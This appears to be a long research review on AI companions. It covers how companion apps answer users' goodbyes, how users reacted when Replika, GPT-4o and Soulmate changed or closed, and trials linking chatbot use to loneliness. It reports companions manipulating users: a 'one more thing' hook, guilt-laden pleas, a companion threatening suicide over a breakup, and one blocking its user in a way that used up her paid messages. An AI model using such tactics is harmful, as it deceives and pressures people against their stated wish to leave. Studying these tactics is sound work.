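Some companions let users leave but encourage them to come back. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. When one man left for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear that night how it went. This reply gave him a reason to return, but it fits none of the six tactics because it did nothing to delay him.

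*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of assistants' behaviour, uses a broader definition that would probably cover that reply. The definition includes any uncalled-for tactic that prolongs a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency, such as cliffhangers, unfinished topics and remarks like "I thought you forgot about me". An audit using this definition would probably find a rate higher than 37%, but it would also count more ordinary friendliness, such as a friend asking how the day went. The test's instructions treat users who have asked for a companion separately.

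### Do these replies keep people talking?

The audit did not test whether these replies work, so in Study 2 De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. A message then told participants that the required time was over and that they should send a farewell. They picked one of three, such as "I'm going to head off now", and Jessie replied with one of six messages, chosen at random. One was a neutral goodbye, and the other five each used a different tactic from the audit, leaving out the rare one of ignoring the goodbye.

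Participants could then leave, using a prominent button, or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. They received 17 cents for each extra minute, but the researchers didn't tell them this beforehand, so the money gave them no reason to stay. On average, they did the following after Jessie's reply:

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
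| "One more thing" (fear of missing out) | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. The promise of one more thing was the most effective. People who got that reply stayed 6.2 times as long as the neutral group, wrote 7 times as many words and sent almost 16 times as many messages.

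The study's widely quoted headline, that manipulative farewells increase engagement by "up to 14 times", refers only to the number of messages sent after this one reply. It seems to count the increase over the neutral group:

(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 = 14.7

The ratio is so large mainly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost nothing. The most effective reply, the promise of one more thing, produced about three more messages, averaging under five words each, and 82 more seconds of chat. The other four tactics kept people in the chat for an extra 26 to 47 seconds. These are still substantial effects for a single sentence, with an effect on time (*d*) of 1.02 for the promise and between 0.38 and 0.60 for the rest.

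Part of the difference may come not from emotion but from the fact that "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, while each of the other replies leaves something open. For example, a participant who wanted to hear the "one more thing" had to write back. A friendly question, such as what the user was doing that evening, might also have kept people for a while. Comparing the tactics with such a question would show how much of the effect comes from manipulation and how much from inviting an answer.

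### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how much they had wanted to keep chatting for enjoyment. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after Jessie promised one more thing. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after each of the five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that angry participants wrote a quick protest and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

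These results come from a mediation analysis, so they are weaker evidence than those in the table above. Participants also rated their feelings from memory, after they had decided whether to stay.

De Freitas and colleagues then read 250 of the conversations, all from people who had sent at least one more message. In 75%, participants said again that they were leaving. They were polite in 43%, curious in 31% and hostile in 15%. One person answered an emotional plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". When Jessie asked another whether she mattered at all, the participant assured her that she had been more than enough. Someone Jessie had metaphorically grabbed by the arm offered to come back after eight that evening.

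Politeness was most common after the premature-exit and emotional-neglect replies, at about 55% for each. These figures cover only people who kept writing, and those who cared least about being polite had probably already left. Even so, many adults softened their goodbye to a program they had met 15 minutes earlier. The "computers are social actors" hypothesis predicts this, since it is rude to walk away while somebody is still talking to you. The mediation analysis could not detect this effect because the questionnaire didn't ask about politeness. People may be polite without feeling guilty, in which case a companion could delay them without causing enough guilt to register on a scale.

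### Longer conversations and suspicious users

In Study 3, 1,160 people talked to the companion for 5 or 15 minutes and then received either the neutral goodbye or the promise of one more thing. The promise again kept people much longer, but the length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to its effect. If these replies exploit a bond with the companion, the promise should have worked better after the longer conversation.

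The study also confirmed that people who got the promise were more curious but did not enjoy themselves more. After the longer chat, their curiosity averaged 68 out of 100, compared with 52 in the neutral group, and their enjoyment averaged 57, compared with 58.

De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the tactic doesn't need a deep relationship to work. That seems right for this tactic, because people can be curious about what a stranger was going to say. But Study 3 is weak evidence about the other tactics, because people are less likely to feel that they owe a stranger their company. Ten extra minutes of chat is also a very small test of what a relationship adds.

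Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of a later version of the work, adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity. The researchers call this a "cognitive defense". All the participants knew that Jessie was an AI, yet the replies still worked. Being suspicious of the message's purpose does seem to help.

This defence may be least useful against the promise of one more thing, where users need it most. Only 4% of the people who wrote back after that promise reacted negatively, compared with 33% after the restraint reply. In a further experiment on the risks to companies, people who received the promise were no more likely to say they would stop using the app than people who received a neutral goodbye. Warning users about the tactic might make them more suspicious, which researchers could test by warning half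 the participants before they start chatting.

### Is a longer chat a harm?

The participants said goodbye only because the researchers told them to. They had nowhere in particular to go, so staying an extra 82 seconds mattered little to them. A user with a bus to catch would probably ignore the reply. The experiment therefore shows that a reply can prolong a conversation after a goodbye, but it is weaker evidence that a reply can keep someone from something they want to do.

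De Freitas and colleagues argue that the tactics are manipulative because people stayed longer without enjoying the conversation more. Most of those who kept writing also repeated that they wanted to leave. This is good reason to think that the extra time did not benefit them, and that a company shouldn't count it as a sign of satisfaction. But the findings don't show that staying harmed participants, and the researchers did not ask whether they later regretted it.

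In the experiment, the researchers had inserted Jessie's promise of one more thing, and the chatbot had nothing in particular to add until the participant asked. A novelist who ends a chapter on a cliffhanger also arouses curiosity, which is not harmful in itself, but the novelist has usually written the next chapter. A companion that makes a false promise to delay its user is deceiving her, even if she loses only a minute.

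The case for real harm depends mostly on timing and repetition. A user who says goodbye every night and stays an extra 82 seconds loses about eight hours a year, which is little compared with the time people spend on their phones. The loss would be more serious if the extra minute at bedtime regularly turned into an hour, or if the user began to put off seeing friends because leaving the app had become unpleasant. But users may soon stop responding to the promise of one more thing if the thing is usually dull. A single session with a ten-minute limit cannot show which of these happens.

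Chen and Hiniker raise a different concern, that companions which beg and cling may give young adults a distorted idea of how a healthy partner behaves. They did not test this in their interviews, but one participant said that when she told her companion she wanted to break up, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't real, but it frightened her, and she said she was scared to try another AI relationship.

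### Did the companies intend it?

An audit can show what an app replied, but not why. De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" the moment of farewell, which suggests that the replies are deliberate, but they also list the origin of the replies as an open question. According to the technology firm msg global, De Freitas has said that companies may not always realise what their chatbots are doing.

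There are at least four ways in which a manipulative farewell could arise:

- The company could instruct the model to discourage people from leaving.
- It could train the model to maximise engagement, or keep whichever version produces the longest chats. Since manipulative farewells make chats longer, this could favour them without anyone having written one.
- The model could have learned from romantic fiction and role-play, in which lovers often beg each other to stay.
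- The user who created the character could have made it possessive.

Some of the replies look like role-play. The one in which the character grabs the user's arm puts the action between asterisks, as people often do in online role-play. The companion that threatened suicide was a character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book. A model told to play such a character might well produce the threat without any encouragement from the company.

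Flourish produced none of these replies, which shows that an app can avoid them. This does little to explain why the other apps produce them, because Flourish is a wellness app whose makers had both less reason to prolong chats and no need for characters who act like jealous lovers. Replika is more informative because it does not offer a range of characters written by other users, so such characters cannot explain its rate of 31%. The company's instructions, its training methods and the model's training data remain possible explanations.

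Features that somebody had to program are stronger signs of intention. Rauh and colleagues found that all five apps they examined encouraged users in some way to return regularly. Three gave virtual currency for opening the app each day, and Replika showed the companion's figure in the background when it asked users to subscribe. These features show that the companies want engagement and are willing to use the relationship to get it, but not that anyone wanted the companion to respond to goodbyes in a particular way.

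Chen and Hiniker describe a case that is harder to classify. When one woman argued with her companion on the app BIMOBIMO, it would angrily block her, and she had to win it back. This used up her free messages, after which she had to pay for more, so the company gains from these quarrels whether or not it planned them. The case is one of the few documented in which a commercial companion rejects its user outright.

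To find out what a company intended, investigators would need its instructions to the model and its records of how different versions performed. Outsiders could still compare the app with an openly available model by giving both the same character description. If only the app's character begged users to stay, the description alone could not be the cause.

For some purposes, it does not matter whether a company intended these replies. Rauh and colleagues define a "dark pattern" as any interface that manipulates information or choices to benefit the designer at the user's expense, regardless of intent. The user loses the same 82 seconds either way. Intention affects how much blame a company deserves, and the origin of the replies affects how to stop them. A company can quickly delete an instruction, but changing what a model has learned from thousands of love stories takes more work. Whatever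 companies knew before August 2025, they can now easily check how their apps reply to a goodbye.

### Guilt after months together

As De Freitas and colleagues had thought possible, guilt explained none of the effects in Study 2. People mostly feel guilty towards those they are close to, and participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Telling participants "I exist solely for you" extended the conversation less than any other tactic, and may have made them less curious to hear more.

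The Harvard Gazette reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. A plea that sounds absurd from a stranger may be much harder to ignore from a partner of six months, so the least effective tactic in the experiment could be one of the most effective in a long relationship.

Chen and Hiniker's interviews suggest how this could happen. One woman had been with her companion for over a year. Each morning she told him she loved him, and he would ask over and over whether she meant it, and she kept swearing that she did. She suspected that some of his messages were the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she also thought he might feel alive only while they were talking. To someone who believes that, closing the app affects the companion as well as ending the conversation. Suspicion about the company's motives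 may then offer little protection, because she can distrust the company and still feel responsible for him.

Another participant decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. The companion's farewell made her think perhaps she shouldn't. When she logged in again several years later, it told her it had missed her.

Similar accounts appear on Reddit. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) quotes a description of Replika users' "guilt and shame" at abandoning a companion by deleting or neglecting their account, and notes that a companion can make these feelings worse by saying it is hurt or afraid.

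People who volunteer for an interview about their AI partner, or post about one online, are probably more attached than most users, so these accounts cannot show how common such guilt is. The experimental evidence is less direct. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports longer randomised trials in which an AI designed to seek a relationship increased users' distress at separation. Distress at losing a companion differs from guilt about leaving it, but both would make a goodbye harder.

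Long use could also have the opposite effect. Someone who has heard the same plea every night for months may treat it as a routine feature of the software, like a reminder to rate the app. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by recruiting people who have used a companion for a long time, randomly varying how it answers their goodbyes for several weeks, and recording how guilty they feel and when they actually leave.

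## What happened when companions changed, refused or shut down

People in experiments have usually known the machine that rejects them for only a few minutes. Companies regularly change, restrict or shut down companions that people have grown attached to, and researchers rely on these events as natural experiments to learn how people react after months with a companion. Users aren't randomly assigned to these events, but each event affects a whole community on a known date, so if people's posts change abruptly on that date, the event is the most likely cause.

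*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 cases of AI companions changing, refusing requests or shutting down on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, a service closed or a character or model disappeared. In most of the others, the companion stayed but ran on a new model, offered less time or memory, or refused things it used to do. Fifteen cases happened for safety or regulatory reasons, 11 for business reasons and five because of technical development, with one case counted under two reasons.

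### Replika in February 2023

Until early February 2023, Replika let paying users engage in erotic role-play with their companions. On 2 February, the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. It objected that the app did not check ages and put children and emotionally fragile people at risk. At about the same time, the role-play stopped everywhere without announcement, although the order did not require Luka to change how companions talked to adults in other countries.

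Companions that had welcomed users' advances now deflected them. Many users wrote that their companion had gone cold or rejected them, and did not see the change as a missing feature. Some users of the free version, which had never included the role-play, also thought their companion's personality had changed.

In a separate study from their audit of farewells, De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the emotion in each of 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit, written by 3,784 users in January and February 2023.

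| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts that mention a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |
| Posts with phrases such as "I feel alone" or "I want to die" | 0.13% | 0.65% |

After the change to Replika, the share of posts that were negative rose from about 25% to 38%. The share is a better measure than the number of negative posts because people posted four times as much after the change. The share didn't rise like this in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the increase.

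The software's labels are rough. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had labeled sad, and 65 explicitly expressed sadness. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing it altogether. In another 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned the writer's mental health. The reaction was real and widespread on the forums, but only a small fraction of all the posts showed someone in serious trouble.

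### When a companion stops being the same individual

De Freitas and colleagues explain these reactions by *identity discontinuity*, the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. A friend who gets a haircut is still the same friend. But if she suddenly lost interest in everyone she used to love, people might say she was not herself, and a few might feel that the person they knew was gone.

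To test this, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion thought and acted as before. Others read that it had lost interest in deep interactions, was cold and rejected their attempts to hang out. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original companion. They then rated how much they would mourn, on a scale from 0 to 100:

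| Imagined update | No way back | Can return to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The cold companion caused far more mourning, and the people who mourned most also tended to feel that it had become someone else. Offering a way back helped when the companion had turned cold but slightly increased mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a change they had not noticed.

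A further experiment, with 302 users, shows that people can mourn a companion that has changed without getting worse. Mourning averaged 14 when the companion stayed the same, 21 when it only became better at understanding language, and 40 when it could now talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with more than 600 of them. Although that companion had not rejected anyone, learning that its love was not exclusive was apparently enough to make users mourn.

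Unlike the Reddit posts, these experiments can establish cause, but the participants only imagined the update. They also rated their mourning and the companion's identity on the same page, so someone who felt strongly about one may have given high ratings to both. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes more specifically that people mourn only when an update disrupts several of the traits by which they recognise a companion and they cannot explain the mismatch away. Otherwise they see a new version of the same companion. This fits another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, in which users thought a companion's identity changed less when it lost its facial expressions than when it became cold.

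People may say "mourning" when they mean disappointment, so De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users about both. The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing their Replika (75 out of 100 for each). But they expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than any other product in the survey, such as a favourite brand (47). Only the loss of a pet scored higher for mourning (75). Replika's chief executive helped recruit the participants through the company's own forums, so they were probably among its most devoted users.

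### The two removals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and many people who had started using it for work came to treat it as a friend or partner. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users. OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

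Between those dates, users who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Someone who picked GPT-4o for comfort could therefore be moved to a different model when she was most upset.

Three studies of the protest measured how many posts expressed attachment, and their answers range from 15% to 78%:

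| Study | Posts | Period | Share expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito, Japanese posts | 74 | 8–9 August 2025 | 78% |
| Naito, English posts | 76 | 8–9 August 2025 | 38% |
| Lai | 1,482 | 6–14 August 2025 | 27% |
| Wu | 57,419 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 15% |

The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) searched for any reaction in the first 48 hours after the removal and counted posts that described the model as a person or partner. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed English posts on X with the hashtag and looked for signs of companionship or a bond. The 15% in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers only posts that gave trust, emotional support or the relationship as a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and most of the posts in that study gave no reason.

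Naito attributes the gap between Japanese and English posts to culture, since Japanese writers may be more willing to describe a change as the loss of a relationship. That is possible, but the people who post about AI on X may differ between the two languages in other ways. Naito was also the only human coder of the 150 posts, with GPT-5 as the second coder. Wu also relied on a language model, GPT-4o mini, for coding and has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts.

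These figures don't measure what share of ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. The protest was also about more than attachment. In Lai's sample, 13% of posts described dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 6% expressed both this dependence and attachment. Among the posts in Wu's sample that made a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% called for access to GPT-4o, and only 1% called for compensation or another remedy.

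Lai also tested whether the loss of choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The first group was not reliably more likely to express grief or attachment. The link with rights is partly unsurprising, because complaining that a company took away a choice is already close to claiming a right. But the results suggest that anger at how OpenAI made the change was partly separate from sorrow over the model.

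The Replika change seems to have caused more grief than the switch to GPT-5. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compared Reddit posts about the two events and found more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of total loss after the Replika change. In both groups, signs of poor mental health were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. The difference between the groups would make sense if most Replika users, unlike most ChatGPT users, came for a relationship.

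### Were the newer models less empathetic?

Many protesters said GPT-4o's successors were cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this by giving three OpenAI models the same 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to an AI. They ran each conversation five times per model, and another AI system scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

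| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The newer models did not differ significantly from GPT-4o in empathy. They were better at recognising a crisis, but somewhat more likely to give advice that they should have left to a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Both scores are imprecise because each model had only five runs, but they are a reason not to treat users' affection for a model as a sign that it was good for them.

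The test does not prove the protesters wrong, however. It used GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, rather than the full model. It also ran the models through OpenAI's interface for programmers, so none of them had any memory of past conversations with the user. The first author's company built the scoring system, and no human rated the replies. The average scores were close to the top of the scale, so they may not reflect differences that people notice, such as rhythm, humour or how readily a model plays along.

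A more basic problem with empathy scores is that a companion can change without becoming less kind. If someone replaced a woman's husband with an equally considerate stranger, a test of considerateness would find no difference. One user Lai quotes, who had named a companion Rui, complained, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

### Companions that drift

Some users report that a companion's personality shifts even when the company has announced no change. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community of more than 27,000 people with AI partners. About 17% of the posts (some 250) were about coping with updates and loss. Roughly a fifth of those described companions changing while the model version supposedly stayed the same. One user wrote that after any time away, the companion seemed "kinda...different".

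A companion may seem to change for several possible reasons. Companies sometimes change models and their instructions without saying so, and ChatGPT began switching between models before OpenAI's staff publicly explained it in detail. A companion may also lose part of its memory, as happened to a user whose chat "glitched" after a deep conversation. Language models also generate words partly at random, so the same model can sound warm one evening and flat the next. Users can't reliably tell these causes apart, but a researcher could by sending a companion the same messages every day for months and checking whether its replies vary more between weeks than within a single day.

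Members of the community try to keep their companions stable. They save conversations, ask the companion to describe its own style and paste the description into a new model, or repeat small daily rituals. Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes Replika users guiding a companion through a system update, as if the companion were the one in difficulty. One ChatGPT user applied for a 13-hour shift to pay for access to GPT-4o.

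Gradual change may be harder to live with than a single large change, because the user has nothing definite to mourn or protest against. She also can't rule out that the companion has cooled towards her in particular, whereas a Replika user in February 2023 could read on the forum that everyone's companion had changed at once.

### When the service closes

A shutdown ends the relationship without the companion becoming cold toward the user. In September 2023, users of the companion app Soulmate learned that it would close in about a week. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, saw them discussing it online and obtained ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American. Banks then collected written answers from 58 users in the days before and after the closure and reported the results in *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024).

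Most users found the loss complicated and described it as a death, either metaphorically or literally. Syracuse University reports that a few were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. Many planned for the end with their companions, and most saved the companion's persona to recreate it on another platform.

How people coped depended on what they took the companion to be. Those who saw it as an idea or a set of data could hope to move it, while those who saw it as tied to the app mourned an irreversible death. Lai suggests that so many GPT-4o users protested instead of moving elsewhere because they thought their companion was inseparable from one model on OpenAI's computers, so only OpenAI could give it back. Consistent with this, only 2% of the posts in Wu's data were mainly about alternatives.

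Banks's participants chose to answer questions about a loss, so people who deleted the app without much distress are probably missing. The study is better evidence of the forms grief can take than of how many users grieve.

Regulation can also shut down companions. New Chinese rules on services that induce emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026, and Sixth Tone reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen dropped their companion features the same day. Qwen's ended at once. Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, but the two apps' servers were not connected. The rules were meant to protect people from dependence, but they also exposed users to the kind of loss that dependence makes painful. One user, Li, faced losing a companion based on a video-game character, whom she saw as a complete person with his own pride and vulnerabilities.

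### What posts can and cannot show

Posts record how people with long-standing companions react to real events, in their own words and often within hours, which no laboratory can reproduce. But people who post are probably more attached than most users, and they write for an audience that may reward grief or outrage. When the number of posts quadruples overnight, many of the writers are also new, so gloomier posts do not mean that the same people have become gloomier.

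Most of these studies also lack a control group of similar users whose companion stayed the same. Do and colleagues come closest to providing one. They analysed 7.1 million posts and comments from companion forums, covering 19 of their 30 events from 90 days before each one to 14 days after. They used three unrelated forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to allow for anything else affecting people at the time. Signs of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and intense grief rose immediately after the events. Several kinds of distress rose more when the change removed or restricted something users relied on for the relationship, such as intimate conversation or access to a particular model.

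This is the best evidence that the reaction is not limited to Replika or GPT-4o, but the average may overstate the effect of a typical change. Do and colleagues included an event only if the companion had disappeared altogether or users had a documented negative reaction, so the average leaves out updates that nobody minded.

The measure of suicidal thoughts also needs care because it comes from software that is right about 90% of the time. When posts expressing such thoughts are rare, most of the posts it flags can be false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 posts expressed suicidal thoughts, the software would correctly flag 90 of them but also flag 990 of the other 9,900, so only about one flagged post in twelve would be genuine. False alarms would not affect a comparison over time if they stayed constant, but they may change in a week when a whole forum is writing about death and loss. Distress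 in a post is also not a diagnosis, so a rise in such posts cannot show how many people became ill.

### Rejection, loss and betrayal

One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote that their AI husband had rejected them for the first time after ten months of marriage, and that they could not stop crying. The post continued, "They changed 4o... They changed what we love". The writer describes being rejected by the companion and losing its earlier version, and blames the company. These experiences often occur together, but they rest on different beliefs and probably lead to different behaviour.

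| Experience | What the user believes | What she is likely to do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | My companion no longer wants me | Doubt herself, try to win it back | Posts that describe coldness or rejection |
| Loss | My companion is gone | Grieve, try to save or recreate it | Banks's survey, ratings of mourning, grief in posts |
| Betrayal | The company took my companion away | Get angry, ask for a refund, protest | Refund requests, #keep4o demands |

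The evidence is strongest for feelings of loss, and it comes from surveys, experiments and posts. The Soulmate closure shows that people grieve even when the companion is affectionate to the end. Feelings of betrayal are also well documented, since users said plainly whom they blamed. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that called GPT-4o's removal "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" and also praised the model's warmth. OpenAI had given such users some reason to feel slighted by asking GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch.

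There is much less evidence about rejection. Users did describe their companions' coldness as rejection, and when De Freitas and colleagues compared posts containing selected words, those with "rejection" were among the most negative. But none of these studies measured self-esteem or belonging, which rejection is supposed to threaten. De Freitas and colleagues' participants imagined a companion that rejected them, then answered questions about mourning, the companion's identity and the value of the app. Lai's measure of relational protest combines words for grief, attachment and betrayal. So it is unknown whether a companion's coldness after a year of use lowers a user's self-esteem more than a single remark from a robot after a game of Connect 4.

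A change in a companion may not feel like rejection. To feel rejected, a user has to believe that the companion now turning her away is the same one that used to love her. If she believes it has been replaced, she has no reason to take its coldness as the original's opinion of her. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", and someone who thinks that is unlikely to care much about the new model's approval. Identity discontinuity may therefore protect users from feeling rejected but cause them grief. The users most exposed to rejection would be those who notice a change but still recognise their companion, as in cases of drift.

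Occasionally a companion rejects someone without any update. Another member of the same community went down on one knee and offered a companion a ring, and she declined, saying that a relationship between a human and an AI could never work. The user responded by trying harder, as Williams's account of rejection would predict, and did not grieve or blame the company. The user courted her and promised never to give up, and she eventually relented.

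## Studies over weeks and months, and who is most affected

People's distress when a companion changes or closes shows how much they relied on it, but not whether it had been good for them. A user who hears something kind from a chatbot every evening might become less lonely, but she might also come to need it or stop calling her friends. To find out which of these happens, researchers have run trials lasting two to four weeks and surveyed people repeatedly over a year.

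### Does heavy use make people lonely?

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

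In the latest version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. For example, an engaging voice did not make people measurably more dependent than text did. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how they would have done without one.

Participants who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, regardless of their assigned condition. The researchers assigned only the voice and the type of conversation, and participants decided how much to chat beyond what the study required, so the extra chatting may not have caused the worse outcomes. Suppose a participant's partner leaves her in the second week. She becomes lonelier and starts spending her evenings with the chatbot, so she ends the month as a lonely heavy user even if the chatbot had no effect or helped a little. Adjusting for how lonely she was on the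 first day would not solve this, because the breakup came later.

Studies that follow people for longer show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) is a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. As Hedrih (2026) explains in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the results suggest that loneliness leads people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may in turn make them lonelier. The order of events rules out the possibility that users were just as lonely all along, but not a third cause, such as a slowly worsening depression that first leads someone to use a chatbot and later to withdraw from friends.

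Evidence from companion apps is weaker. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* summarises a study of Character.AI users by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Users rated their well-being lower if they chatted more often, disclosed more about themselves and had fewer human relationships. Such users have good reasons to feel low that are unrelated to the app.

One experiment allows a rough check on whether heavy use causes loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Software on participants' computers blocked more than thirty assistants. People's usual daily time with AI made no difference to how much their loneliness fell. If heavy use had been making people lonely, the heaviest users should have gained the most from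 the longer break. Loneliness fell further among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. Participants were mostly not companion users, since only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Still, the result for daily use is a reason not to read the correlation in the MIT and OpenAI trial as cause and effect.

### Adding a chatbot and taking it away

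Experiments that vary whether people use a chatbot at all are more informative, though their results seem to conflict at first. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, 155 of the 183 participants completed all three weeks. Participants who chatted with Replika and those who played word games did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

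The Replika users reported a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano treat this as a desire to connect, which sounds healthy, but it might also reflect loneliness. One of the three questions was whether people wanted or needed company "right now", and someone might agree because they felt lonely.

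In the largest experiment, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant, but they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, had more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants, half of whom were asked to talk to AI. The preregistration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), describes the sample as representative of the French population.

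Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when people stop using AI, and their result was consistent with this. Two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than one day without it did. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 of the 625 people answered that survey. The break had no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

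The size of the trials explains much of the apparent conflict, because small trials miss small effects. The third column of the table gives a rough estimate of the smallest difference each trial had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Trial | People | Smallest difference usually detected (*d*) | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 | 0.45 | No significant difference between Replika and word games |
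| MIT and OpenAI | 981 | 0.22 | No significant difference between ways of using a chatbot |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 0.13 | Lower by 0.10 after two weeks without AI |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 0.05 | Higher after four weeks of personal conversations |

If talking to a chatbot raises loneliness by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to make the average user lonelier than about 54% of non-users, the first trial would almost certainly have missed it. The harm in the French experiment could be even smaller. The abstract gives the direction of the changes but not their size, and with some 6,000 people in each group, even a difference of 0.04 standard deviations would be statistically significant. The result from Zhao and colleagues also needs replication, because the effect they found is slightly smaller than their trial could reliably detect.

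Neither experiment shows that approval from AI caused the increase in loneliness. A simpler explanation is that AI replaces contact with other people. When Zhao and colleagues asked those who had gone without AI for two weeks how their social lives had changed, 19% described seeking out more interaction. About 8% had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked AI. Someone who asks a colleague for help with a spreadsheet may end up having lunch with him, which has little to do with whether ChatGPT flatters its users.

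Louis Fréget suggested a different mechanism from Osmonbekov's, in which some AI conversations "may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave people less inclined to go out. This is closer to what the sycophancy experiments would predict. But writing about their personal lives every day for a month might make people brood even without AI, and the French control group did nothing comparable.

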